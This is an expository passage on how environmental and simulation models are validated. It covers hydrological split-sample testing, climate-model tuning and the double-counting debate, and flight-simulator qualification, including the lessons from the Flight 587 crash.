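| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | One river's wet years | Another river's dry years | A river without a gauge, in changed conditions |

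Klemeš claimed no originality for the scheme and regarded passing every test as necessary but not sufficient for an adequate model. That is a much weaker claim than the one critics of groundwater modelling would soon call impossible. Beven and Lane (2022), in *On (in)validating environmental models. 1. Principles for formulating a Turing-like Test*, found few studies that used tests harder than the split-sample test. Among the exceptions, they single out *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, in which Refsgaard and Knudsen used the scheme to test three models on three catchments in Zimbabwe.

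Holding data back also leaves less for calibration, and Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, found that calibrating on the whole record gave more robust parameters than calibrating on part of it. A modeller can test first and then recalibrate on the whole record, but the version that goes into use will not itself have been tested.

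*A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Klemeš's third test. It ranks the years of a record by total flow and assigns the wettest and driest in turn to the training and test data, so that both cover a similar range. This is sensible if the future will resemble the record, since it keeps an unlucky split from distorting the result, but it doesn't show how well the model would work in a drier climate.

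### From wet years to dry ones

Southeast Australia is a good place to run the differential test because its rainfall varies so much from decade to decade. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, took 216 catchments there and three models with between four and seven parameters. They calibrated each model on every ten-year period in the record and tested it on every other period that didn't overlap, which came to as many as 156 tests for a single catchment. For each test they computed

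loss = ε(D→R) / ε(R→R) − 1,

where ε(D→R) is the error in period R with parameters from period D, and ε(R→R) is the error when the model is calibrated on R itself. Dividing by the second term removes the error that the model would have made anyway.

When the two periods had similar rainfall, the typical loss was 18% to 20%, which is normal when a model is used outside its calibration period. When the calibration period was 15% wetter than the test period, the loss rose to about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. The loss was smaller when models calibrated in dry years were tested in wet ones. Models calibrated in wet years consistently overestimated flow in dry ones. When average rainfall differed by 10% to 20% and potential evaporation by 1% to 2%, the total flow was wrong by about 20% on average. A water company in a drying region that relied on a model calibrated in wet years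 would plan for more water than it received.

These averages conceal large differences between rivers. On the Rose River, calibrations from wet and dry decades gave nearly the same flows, while on Pranjip Creek they gave very different ones. Coron and colleagues couldn't find a property of the catchments that explained the difference, although the worst cases were in places where little of the rain becomes runoff. A modeller therefore has to run the test on the river in question. The team suspected that calibration often makes up for a wrong water balance, for example by hiding groundwater that leaks into the next valley, and that the correction stops working when the amounts change. (Climate modellers have the same trouble with errors that cancel.)

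Beven and Lane warn that a failed test may rule out one set of parameters without ruling out the model's equations, because another set that fitted the wet years nearly as well might also have fitted the dry ones. GLUE would have kept that second set, but a search for the single best fit discards it.

### Machine-learned flow models

Since about 2018 the strongest competitors to models built from water stores and flows have been neural networks, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the weather day by day and keeps a running summary of it. An LSTM trained on hundreds of rivers at once usually beats the conventional models, although the gap may be closing. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) used AI agents to help refine a conventional model with 35 parameters per catchment. On 593 American catchments, the model reached a median efficiency of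 0.765 in years held back from training, against 0.751 and 0.754 for two LSTMs. On 505 drier Australian catchments not used in its design, it scored 0.778, against 0.762 and 0.753. Averaging several LSTMs still gave slightly better results in Britain and the United States. These close scores show equifinality between whole kinds of model, since the conventional model is made of water stores and an LSTM has no part designed to represent water.

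Models that fit past flows equally well can differ greatly in a flood larger than any on record. The output of an LSTM, a type of neural network, is typically a weighted sum of internal values that each lie between −1 and 1. Once training has fixed the weights, the flow it can predict therefore has an upper limit, however hard it rains. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss catchments and found that this limit was well below the most extreme flows in the training data. Hybrid models, which combine a neural network with physical stores, may do a little better. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found them about as accurate as an LSTM in most cases, with slightly smaller errors and higher predicted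 peaks in the most extreme ones.

The model with the better overall score can also be worse at predicting floods. *EvoBench* (2026) compares learned models with the National Water Model, which the US weather agency runs. In one group of rivers, the LSTM had the higher efficiency, 0.637 against 0.562. But for the highest 1% of flows in the benchmark's core group of rivers, the LSTM underestimated flow by 34% and the National Water Model by 13%. The LSTM was a single network with fewer inputs than the best ones use, and the agency had calibrated the National Water Model separately, so the exact gap may not carry over to other comparisons.

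Li and colleagues estimate how small a share of possible conditions a record covers. If six quantities such as rainfall, temperature and soil moisture can each take ten levels, there are a million combinations, and 40 years of daily data can include at most 1.5% of them. This estimate exaggerates the gap, since many combinations, such as deep snow in a heatwave, never occur. But a warming climate will produce some combinations missing from the record.

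Their benchmark needs no measurements from those conditions because it runs a model twice on invented weather, changes one thing between the runs, and checks the difference against physical law. For example, warmer air with the same rainfall must reduce runoff, and a storm added on Tuesday must not change Monday's flow. Of the 28 models that could take at least five of the 37 tests, only three passed every test they took, and those were reference models built to be exact. An LSTM already trained for flood forecasting failed six of its eleven tests. Conventional models passed 76% of their tests and learned models passed 74%, although the two groups did not all take the same tests. Most failures were wrong responses to a change or impossible internal values, and few came from losing water over the long run.

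Such tests can rule out a model that breaks the laws of physics, but both calibrations of the forest pass, since they conserve water and predict more flow after the felling. Choosing between 56 mm and 50 mm still requires a measurement under the trees.

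## Climate models tuned to the past and used beyond it

Climate models contain many numbers that nobody can measure directly, and scientists have only one planet's temperature record to adjust them against. They then use the models to project the climate with more carbon dioxide in the air than at any point in that record. They also know how much the world has warmed before they build a model, so it is hard to say whether matching that warming tests the model.

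### What modellers adjust

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and computes how air, water and heat move between the cells. The cells are typically 25 to 300 km wide, far larger than most clouds, so modellers represent clouds with simplified formulas. These formulas contain uncertain numbers, such as how fast ice crystals fall and how readily droplets turn into rain, which modellers tune to fit observations. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017), Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues explain that some of them avoid the word "calibration" because tuning also compensates, intentionally or not, for faults in the formulas.

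Their main target is the energy balance. The Earth receives an average of about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and returns nearly all of it to space as heat and reflected light. An error of 1 watt in a model's balance typically makes its surface 0.5 to 1.5 °C too warm or too cold. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts, but scientists know this figure only to within several watts. A 5% error in the effect of clouds can therefore shift the model's temperature by as much as all the warming since the start of the industrial era.

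One parameter that modellers tune is the fall speed of ice crystals. If the crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modellers run the atmosphere model for a few years with sea temperatures set to observed values, and adjust the fall speed until the absorbed sunlight and the heat lost to space are both close to the measured 240 watts per square metre. Then they connect the ocean model and check that the temperature settles at a realistic level. In a 2014 survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as this balance right.

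More than one set of parameter values can produce an acceptable climate model, which is another case of equifinality. In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen and colleagues (2012) tuned the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's model in three different ways and found all three versions plausible. The choice of tuning affected the model's response to carbon dioxide less than they had expected, but this reassuring result did not hold for the institute's next model.

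### Errors that cancel in the past

How much a model warms depends on its forcing and its sensitivity. Forcing is the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the energy balance. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. For a forcing F that grows gradually, Hourdin and colleagues give an approximation that amounts to

ΔT ≈ F / (α + κ),

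where α is the extra heat the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming and κ is the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat. A small α means a high sensitivity.

The forcing from greenhouse gases is fairly well known. The forcing from aerosols is not. These are small particles, many of them from industry, that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. A modeller can therefore match the past with a low sensitivity and weak aerosol cooling, or with a high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling. Here are two invented models with values in the range of real ones (forcings in watts per square metre):

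| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 2.8 °C | 5.3 °C |
| α + κ | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.85 °C | 0.86 °C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 6.0 and aerosol cooling halves | 2.75 °C | 3.75 °C |

The two models' total warming so far is too similar for temperature measurements to tell them apart, but they end up a degree apart once greenhouse gases dominate and the air gets cleaner.

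Real models showed this pattern. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found that total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, and that the models with higher sensitivity had smaller forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback in the modeled 20th century temperature response* (Crook and Forster, 2011) found that models generally reproduced the temperature record well, but each for different reasons.

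None of this proves that anyone deliberately tuned a model to match the observed warming. There are other explanations, and the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. A team can also match the warming without trying to, for example by leaving a sensitive parameter alone once the warming looks right, or by adding a new aerosol process only when the model warms too much.

Making a model match past warming can require a setting that observations don't support. One American model, GFDL-CM3, warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols affected clouds too strongly. After finishing the model, its developers found that it warmed more realistically if cloud droplets turned to rain at a smaller size, but the size required was below what observations supported.

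### A model tuned to the temperature record

In most such cases, outsiders can only guess at what the developers did. But *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes in detail how the Hamburg model was tuned to match past warming.

The previous version of the model had a sensitivity of 3.5 °C and already warmed more than the real world. In 2013 the team corrected several programming errors in it, some of which affected clouds and the conservation of energy. Low tropical clouds in the corrected model vanished quickly as it warmed, so its sensitivity doubled to about 7 °C, a less reasonable value than the model had produced with the errors.

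The team did not want to restore the errors and had no plans to add aerosol effects that could offset the warming. It decided to lower the sensitivity itself, aiming for about 3 °C. The standard way to measure sensitivity is to quadruple carbon dioxide and run the full model for 150 years, after a preparatory run that can take months of real time. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a shortcut that took one night. They ran the atmosphere alone for ten years, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, measured how much more heat escaped for each degree of warming, and scaled the old sensitivity accordingly:

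new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × α_old / α_new.

The most effective way to control the sensitivity was to change the rate at which small convective clouds mix with the surrounding air. In an early test, the team raised this rate tenfold. But the sensitivity rose again to 4.8 °C during later work, and some of the settings that lowered it made the Arctic sea ice too thin or tropical land too dry. The team settled on a compromise with a sensitivity of 2.8 °C. The average of 100 simulations of the period since 1850 closely matched the observed warming.

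Mauritsen and Roeckner then used a much simpler model to estimate the warming with a climate sensitivity of 7 °C. With the same forcing, the world would have warmed about 0.5 °C more than it did. Making aerosol cooling more than twice as strong corrected the overall warming but left the simulated world too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then levelled off while greenhouse gases kept rising, so the stronger cooling could not offset the extra warming in every decade. The timing of the warming can therefore help distinguish models that agree on the total, much as measuring the flow into the rivers could distinguish two aquifer models that the well data could not. Even so, Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match with the record a necessary but insufficient test.

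Modellers disagree about whether this kind of tuning is proper. In the 2014 survey, 35% of respondents rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30% would not consider it at all. Those who use the warming record see no reason to ignore one of their best observations, while those who refuse want to keep it as an independent check.

Dommenget and Rezny (2018), in *A caveat note on tuning in the development of coupled climate models*, experimented with a simple climate model and found that tuning could improve its fit to the past without significantly improving its projections. Tuning also introduced errors in one part of the model that offset errors in another. Hourdin and colleagues describe how improving the cloud formula can then make the model fit the data worse, because the error elsewhere is no longer offset. The developers may then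 reject the improvement.

### Whether the same data can tune a model and confirm it

Many climate scientists hold that data used for tuning cannot also count in a model's favour. They call this double counting. Philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disagree. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013), they treat a model as a family of versions, one for each setting of its parameters. The probability that the family gives to the data is an average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each setting was before anyone saw the data:

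P(data | model) = Σ P(data | setting i) × P(setting i | model).

Suppose two climate models each have four equally plausible settings. The observed record has probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 under the first model's settings, an average of 0.2, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 under the second's, an average of 0.05. The record favours the first model's first setting over its other settings, which is tuning. It also favours the first model over the second by four to one, which is confirmation. The modeller has used the data for both purposes in one calculation without double-counting.

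Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in a study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who compared models driven by both human and natural influences with models driven by human influences alone. Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to narrow the range of aerosol cooling, and found that only models with both influences were among the best fits. Plausibility also matters, so the version of GFDL-CM3 that matched the warming deserves less credit than its fit suggests. It needed a droplet size that observations had already shown to be unlikely.

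The philosopher John Worrall has defended the opposite rule, that data used to set a theory's free parameters support those values over others but add no support for the theory itself. Ptolemaic astronomers adjusted their system to reproduce the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards, whereas this motion follows from the basic geometry of Copernicus's system. It seems right that the observation should count more for Copernicus's theory.

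Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, show when this rule holds. Take two formulas for predicting z from x and y,

z = ax + by + c and z = dx + ey² + f,

with no allowance for error. Each has three unknowns, so three observations are enough to fix them, and in their example both formulas then fit perfectly. The fit tells nobody which formula is right. At a fourth point the first formula predicts 10 and the second about 11.1. The observed value is 10, so only this fresh observation decides between them. The rule works here because either formula could have matched the first three points equally well. Most climate models are different, since they match the data only approximately and some cannot match them at any setting.

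Fresh data also help when one model is more flexible than another. In cross-validation, a modeller leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest, checks its prediction for the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. In an example with six data points, Steele and Werndl found that the model with an extra parameter fitted the full set slightly better but had an average error of 19.0 on the points left out, against 13.8 for the simpler model. Another method, the Akaike information criterion, fits each model to all the data and adds a penalty for each parameter. Both methods still use all the data to tune the final model, so even here the modeller may double-count data, as long as the comparison corrects for each model's flexibility.

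The Bayesian case holds only if evidence that shaped people's initial confidence in a model isn't counted again as support for it. Climate modellers chose which processes to include while knowing how much the world had warmed, so their initial confidence in their models may already reflect that warming. It is also hard to say how well the data would fit a model that nobody has thought of, so a Bayesian calculation can support one known model over another without showing that either is good.

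Some climate scientists go further and doubt that we can learn much from past data about a climate that nobody has experienced. If they are right, we can't use the past to tune or confirm a model of the future. Holding back part of the record doesn't help, and neither does cross-validation, which assumes that new observations will come from the same process as the old ones.

Steele and Werndl seem right that reusing data is not a mistake in itself. As with the aquifer forecasts, the value of a match depends on how easily a wrong model could have produced it. The decade-by-decade record is therefore more useful than the total warming, because at least some wrong combinations of sensitivity and aerosol cooling fail to reproduce it. Readers can judge a match this way only if the developers report what they tuned and what they tried first, which the major international comparison of the early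 2010s did not require.

### Judging a model by its purpose

Both sides of that dispute can leave it unclear what the data are supposed to confirm. Every climate model is known to be false in some respects, so there is no need to test whether it is true. Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, proposes instead testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Steele and Werndl adopt the same approach and give the example of testing whether a certain model can predict the change in average surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 °C, given a stated path of emissions.

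A model can be adequate for one question and useless for another. Some climate models replace the ocean with a motionless layer of water that stores heat. They run much faster than models with a full ocean, and they are reasonable tools for estimating how much the surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They can't be used to predict how ocean currents would change, because they have none. Climate models also simulate changes in global temperature much better than absolute temperatures, which they get wrong by several degrees in many regions. Those errors may be acceptable to someone estimating the change, but not to someone predicting when a particular glacier will reach melting point.

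Adequacy also depends on who uses the model and how. A forecaster who corrects for a known bias can work with a model that would mislead someone who took its output at face value. This makes it harder for developers to vouch for a model that others will use. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from the study of microbes to raise this problem for processed datasets, and argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce the data are not the ones who use them. Similarly, planners and engineers often use projections from climate models they did not help build.

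The more serious objection is that climate models are hardest to test for the purpose people care about most, projecting the future climate. Nobody can check a projection for 2100 today, and at most one of the emission paths that modellers simulate will happen. Modellers have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether a model reproduces past warming, and then argue that success there carries over to projections. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists further obstacles, including limited observations and the difficulty of judging one part of a model separately. A large error in one component may be harmless as long as another component offsets it, but may become dangerous if the two stop cancelling as the climate warms.

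The philosopher Joel Katzav concludes that climate models should be judged by whether they reveal real possibilities, meaning outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. This is arguably just a different purpose, and one that is easier for a model to meet. An engineer could use such a model to learn whether a sea wall might face a certain flood, but not how probable that flood is. Judging models by purpose does not make the distant future any easier to test, but it does prevent success on one question from being counted as success on another.

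### How past projections turned out

Some climate projections are now old enough for a post-audit like those of the groundwater models. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming.

To separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the models' response, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each projection by its change in forcing and compared this ratio with the observed one. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published the best-known projection in 1988. Its middle scenario got the warming per unit of forcing about right, but it warmed about 50% faster than the world did, largely because it assumed people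 would emit more methane and ozone-depleting industrial gases than they did.

The climate models' record is much better than that of the groundwater models. Correcting the forcing improved the climate projections, whereas correcting the pumping figures in Nebraska would have made the forecast worse. The oldest climate projections also meet the requirement for fresh data, because they were made in the 1970s, before most of the warming had happened, and could not have been tuned to it.

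The result covers only the average temperature of the globe, and is little evidence of how well the models predict rainfall in a particular country. Natural variation obscures short trends, so a projection could be somewhat wrong and still count as consistent with observations. The corrected score also depends on estimates of the real forcing, including the forcing from aerosols. The 17 projections were tested against overlapping periods of the same climate history, so they amount to fewer than 17 independent tests.

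Good results from old models do not guarantee good results from new ones. Modelling centres pool their simulations in rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In the sixth round, CMIP6, whose results arrived from about 2019, the models' sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous round. Several of the most sensitive models warmed faster in recent decades than the world did. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that some were also too cold in the late twentieth century, like the model in their 7 °C experiment.

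The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had usually based its projections of global temperature on the plain spread of the models. In its 2021 report, it instead began by estimating the sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, the warming record and ancient climates, and put it at probably between 2.5 and 4 °C. It then projected future temperatures by combining a simple model set to that sensitivity with studies that adjusted the CMIP6 projections in light of observed warming. The models that warmed too fast stayed in the archive but had less influence on the headline figures. For many regional effects, the IPCC reported what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, so how soon each model reached that level mattered less.

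Weighting models by how well they reproduce past warming again raises the question of double counting. The Hamburg model would score well because its developers tuned it to the same record. A model whose developers chose not to use the record might score worse, even though the record would be a more independent test of it. The ancient climates and cloud physics are valuable partly because fewer modellers have tuned to them.

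A newer kind of observation counts against models at the low end of the sensitivity range. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) compared models with satellite measurements of the growing gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. Models with low sensitivity, especially below 2.5 °C, failed to reproduce the trend since 2001. Modellers have long tuned the size of this gap, but probably not its trend, which became clear only recently.

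### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Agreement among thirty climate models is weaker evidence than agreement among thirty independent models would be, because modelling centres borrow code from one another, read the same papers and tune to the same observations. Hourdin and colleagues show that four model versions from three centres use the same formula for the fall speed of ice crystals. Two successive Hamburg models have the same atmosphere component and the same climate sensitivity, so the second model's agreement with the first adds little evidence.

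Statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 30 models with a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.3, or 3.3. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, used other methods on 24 models of the time and found that they were worth about eight independent ones.

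Shared errors are also hard to find, because comparing the models with each other does not reveal them (two smart-home simulators also had shared blind spots). Many climate models produce a nonexistent second band of tropical rain in the Pacific and make the eastern tropical oceans too warm. Scientists know about these faults only because they can observe the present climate, and they cannot check in the same way for faults that will appear only in a warmer climate.

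The high sensitivities in CMIP6 may be an example of models changing together. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite evidence that they reflect a field-wide change in how modellers represent clouds outside the tropics. The change might be an improvement, but the models that adopted it did not arrive at high sensitivity independently. In earlier rounds, sensitivities may have been too uniformly low. There were fewer highly sensitive models than one would expect if sensitivity varied at random during development. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest that other teams may have discarded such models, as they did with their own at 7 °C, though nobody knows how often this happened.

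One remedy is to publish the model versions that developers would normally throw away. Climate scientists at the blog RealClimate want modelling groups to contribute alternative tunings so that the collection of models reflects more of the real uncertainty. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest deliberately building versions with unusually high or low sensitivity and testing them against the temperature record and evidence from ancient climates. If a version with a sensitivity of 5 °C passes those tests as easily as one with 3 °C, the tests can't be used to choose between them.

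## Flight simulators used to certify pilots

Aviation has officially certified agents largely in simulators for longer than any other field, although the agents are human pilots. Unlike climate modellers, aviation regulators can fit an aircraft with instruments, fly it, and compare the recording with what the simulator does. This comparison works well for ordinary flying but much less well for emergencies that would endanger a test pilot.

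For many years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted simulators only as an addition to training in the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), simulators had improved so much by 1980 that the agency began that year to accept the better ones for up to 100% of the training, testing and checking it requires of airline pilots. An experienced pilot can therefore qualify on a new type of airliner without having flown it. The pilot's first flight in it may carry passengers, with a supervising pilot in the next seat.

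### How the FAA qualifies a simulator

Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for judging these simulators. It divides full flight simulators, which reproduce a particular cockpit, into four levels from A to D, with D the most demanding. The FAA approves each machine separately and lists what it may be used for.

The airline or training company that runs the simulator has to compile a test guide. For each test, the guide gives data from a real flight, usually supplied by the aircraft's manufacturer, along with the aircraft's weight, the weather and the pilot's control movements. A tester sets up the same conditions in the simulator, makes the same control movements, and compares the two recordings. The simulator passes if

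| y_sim(t) − y_aircraft(t) | ≤ tolerance,

where y is the quantity under test, such as airspeed or pitch angle. The company may correct known instrument errors in the flight data but may not otherwise alter them, so it can't adjust the data to suit the simulator.

One test measures the delay a simulator adds to the aircraft's response. The simulator needs time to compute the motion and draw the view, and too much added delay would make the aircraft feel sluggish and tempt the pilot to overcorrect. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) allows 100 milliseconds of added delay for the instruments and the motion platform, and 120 for the view outside. If a real airliner starts to roll 150 milliseconds after the pilot turns the control wheel, the simulator's platform has to respond within 250 milliseconds and its view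 within 270.

A failed test doesn't always keep a simulator out of use. If a machine submitted for Level D misses the tolerances for cockpit sound, for example, the FAA may approve it at Level C. Pilots who are qualified on the aircraft also fly the simulator and confirm that it handles like the real one. Their statement covers only "the normal operating envelope". FAA staff return for regular evaluations and may also arrive unannounced. (The UN's credibility assessment for virtual driving tests similarly requires evidence about the simulator itself.)

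Engineers describe the validated envelope of a simulator's flight model mainly with two angles. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the sideslip angle measures how far to one side of the nose the air comes from. A simulator may match the aircraft closely at the small angles of normal flight but be badly wrong at large ones.

### The evidence for qualifying pilots this way

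The main evidence that simulators can be trusted to certify pilots is that airlines have relied on them since the 1980s. Supervisors watch newly qualified pilots fly the real aircraft, so they would soon notice if pilots who had passed in a simulator regularly couldn't manage a normal approach. Fatal airline accidents have also become much rarer, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so the accident rate can't show how much simulators contributed.

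This record is also less informative about rare emergencies. Pilots practise engine failures after take-off extensively in simulators, but few ever have one in service. Test pilots can at least measure how an aircraft flies with one engine shut down, but there may be little flight data for simulating an aircraft that rolls onto its side or falls after a stall, and few real cases to show whether the training worked.

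### The crash of Flight 587

American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from Kennedy airport in New York on November 12, 2001, behind a Japan Air Lines jet. The first officer was flying. The aircraft flew through that jet's wake turbulence twice. The second time, it was already banked 23° to the left, and the wake would have rolled it about 10° further. A modest turn of the control wheel could have corrected this.

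The first officer turned the wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. The rudder is a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Over the next few seconds, the first officer pushed the pedals fully one way and then the other. The sideslip grew until the load on the fin was about twice the highest load expected in service, and the fin broke off. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, all 260 people aboard and 5 on the ground died.

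The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) attributes the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It lists as contributing factors the design of the A300-600's rudder controls and elements of a programme the airline had created to teach pilots to recover from upsets. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a bank of more than 45°.

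The investigators criticised one simulator exercise in particular. The instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet, then pressed a button that rolled the aircraft about 10° one way and past 90° the other. To make sure it rolled that far, American had programmed the simulator to ignore the wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds. The pilots didn't know the simulator was ignoring their inputs, and their instructors told them to react quickly.

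| | In the exercise | In the real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Bank after meeting a wake | Past 90° | Usually 30° or less, and never above 60°, in pilots' reports from large airliners |
| First response to the controls | None | A strong roll when the pilot turned the wheel |
| Pedal travel at full rudder, at 240 knots | 10.3° to 18.9° | Limited to 7.9° by design |
| Sideways force on the pilot | Not reproduced | Strong when the pilot used a lot of rudder |

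The pedal figures come from a December 2002 study in which six pilots repeated the exercise for the NTSB. They tried four set recovery methods, ranging from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° for every method, so anyone judging them by how far the aircraft rolled would have had no reason to prefer the gentler ones.

The exercise may explain why the first officer kept reversing the rudder. In the simulator, large control movements had no effect at first, but in the real aircraft they produced an immediate roll to the right. The first officer could have mistaken that roll for the second, larger roll of the exercise and tried to stop it with full left wheel and rudder. At 240 knots the pedals could move only about 30% as far as on the ground, so full rudder may have felt like a moderate amount. If the first officer had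 stopped moving the pedals at any time before the fin broke, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

### How much the simulator was to blame

The simulator was officially in good standing, and the FAA had carried out its annual evaluation on September 7, 2001, nine weeks before the crash. But the FAA's tests didn't include extreme bank angles, because manufacturers had supplied no flight data for them. The FAA left each airline to decide whether its simulators could support training at those angles.

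American Airlines said it had monitored the angle of attack and sideslip when it designed the exercises, and that both stayed within the range of valid data. Even if they did, the airline had programmed the simulator's controls to stop working, and a perfect model of the airflow would not have corrected that. Checking a simulator's validated envelope therefore requires examining the scenarios as well as the equations.

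American had also received warnings. In May 1997 one of its senior managers wrote that the programme contained "flawed aerodynamic theory", and that simulators that didn't behave like the aircraft were very likely to give pilots false confidence. In June Airbus's chief test pilot wrote to colleagues that simulators were particularly inaccurate at large sideslip angles. In August the manufacturers and the FAA sent American a joint letter that called the programme excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use "rudder first" or "rudder only". Its training video told them to apply rudder smoothly and only in small amounts.

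It is unclear how much the exercise influenced this pilot. The NTSB concluded only that it "could have" given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wakes and a dangerous way of responding to them. The first officer already had a tendency to overreact. A captain recalled a 1997 flight when the first officer responded to a wake with rapid, full rudder movements and then insisted that the training programme required them. The first officer had attended the classroom part in March of that year but started the simulator sessions only in November, so this habit may have come from the classroom or elsewhere.

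The majority of the five-member board listed the rudder design ahead of the training. Two members wanted the opposite order, because investigators had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before the training, and the rudder design had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours of testing and service. Those hours are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because pilots would expose the design's weakness only by using the rudder in an unusual way.

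Whatever part the exercise played in the crash, it shows how someone can learn the wrong response in a simulator and then pass a test by using it. The investigators noted that full control movements were an effective way to recover in the exercise, so an examiner who watched only the recovery would have had no reason to fail a pilot who used them. More sessions might only have strengthened the habit.

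After the crash, American stopped presenting the exercise as a wake encounter. Instructors now put the simulated aircraft into an upset, freeze it while they discuss the situation, and then let the pilot recover. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be safer for teaching pilots about upsets because they would convey less false information.

### Extending the envelope to stalls and upsets

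In 2010 Congress required airlines to train their pilots in full stalls and upsets. A stall happens when the angle of attack becomes so large that air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing loses lift. The FAA found that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft well enough for this training. It also judged that poor simulators may have contributed to several accidents, including Flight 587 and the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009.

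Under the 2016 rules, a simulator used for full-stall training must model the aircraft to at least 10° beyond its stall angle. The Colgan aircraft stalled at about 14° and eventually reached about 27°, which is beyond the required range. The FAA kept the limit at 10° because the aircraft reached 27° only after the pilot had responded wrongly for 30 seconds, and an instructor should stop an exercise long before then. The safety of the training therefore depends partly on the instructor stopping the exercise before the model becomes unreliable.

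The FAA couldn't simply ask for more flight data. Some stalls are too dangerous to test, and the same aircraft may behave differently from one stall to the next. It therefore allowed companies to build stall models from engineering analysis, even though the manufacturer Dassault warned that extending a model beyond the flight data might produce very different behaviour. The FAA's defence was that the training has a limited purpose. Pilots need to recognise a stall and reduce the angle of attack before they deal with any roll. It doesn't matter whether the simulated aircraft rolls 10° left or 20° right, as long as it rolls if the real one tends to. (Parker would call this adequacy for purpose.)

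The agency also tested several stall models in its own Boeing 737 simulator, running about 700 simulated stalls, and concluded that models built from analysis could support the training. The tests are useful evidence about the simulator, but they can't show how well airline pilots trained on such models would recover from a real stall.

Where there are no flight data, the rules rely on the judgement of a pilot who has stalled the real aircraft or a closely related one. Airlines asked whether the pilot could gain this experience in another approved simulator, and the FAA refused. If it had agreed, an error in one simulator could have become the standard for judging the next. A pilot's memory is weaker evidence than a recording, so the accuracy of these simulators is less certain beyond the stall than in ordinary flight.

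The rules also require the instructor to have information about the student's control movements, the aircraft's limits and how far the simulator can be trusted during the manoeuvre. In American's exercise, this information could have revealed dangerous rudder use that the bank angle did not. Existing simulators had to meet the new standards by March 12, 2019, to remain in use for these tasks.

### The 737 MAX simulators

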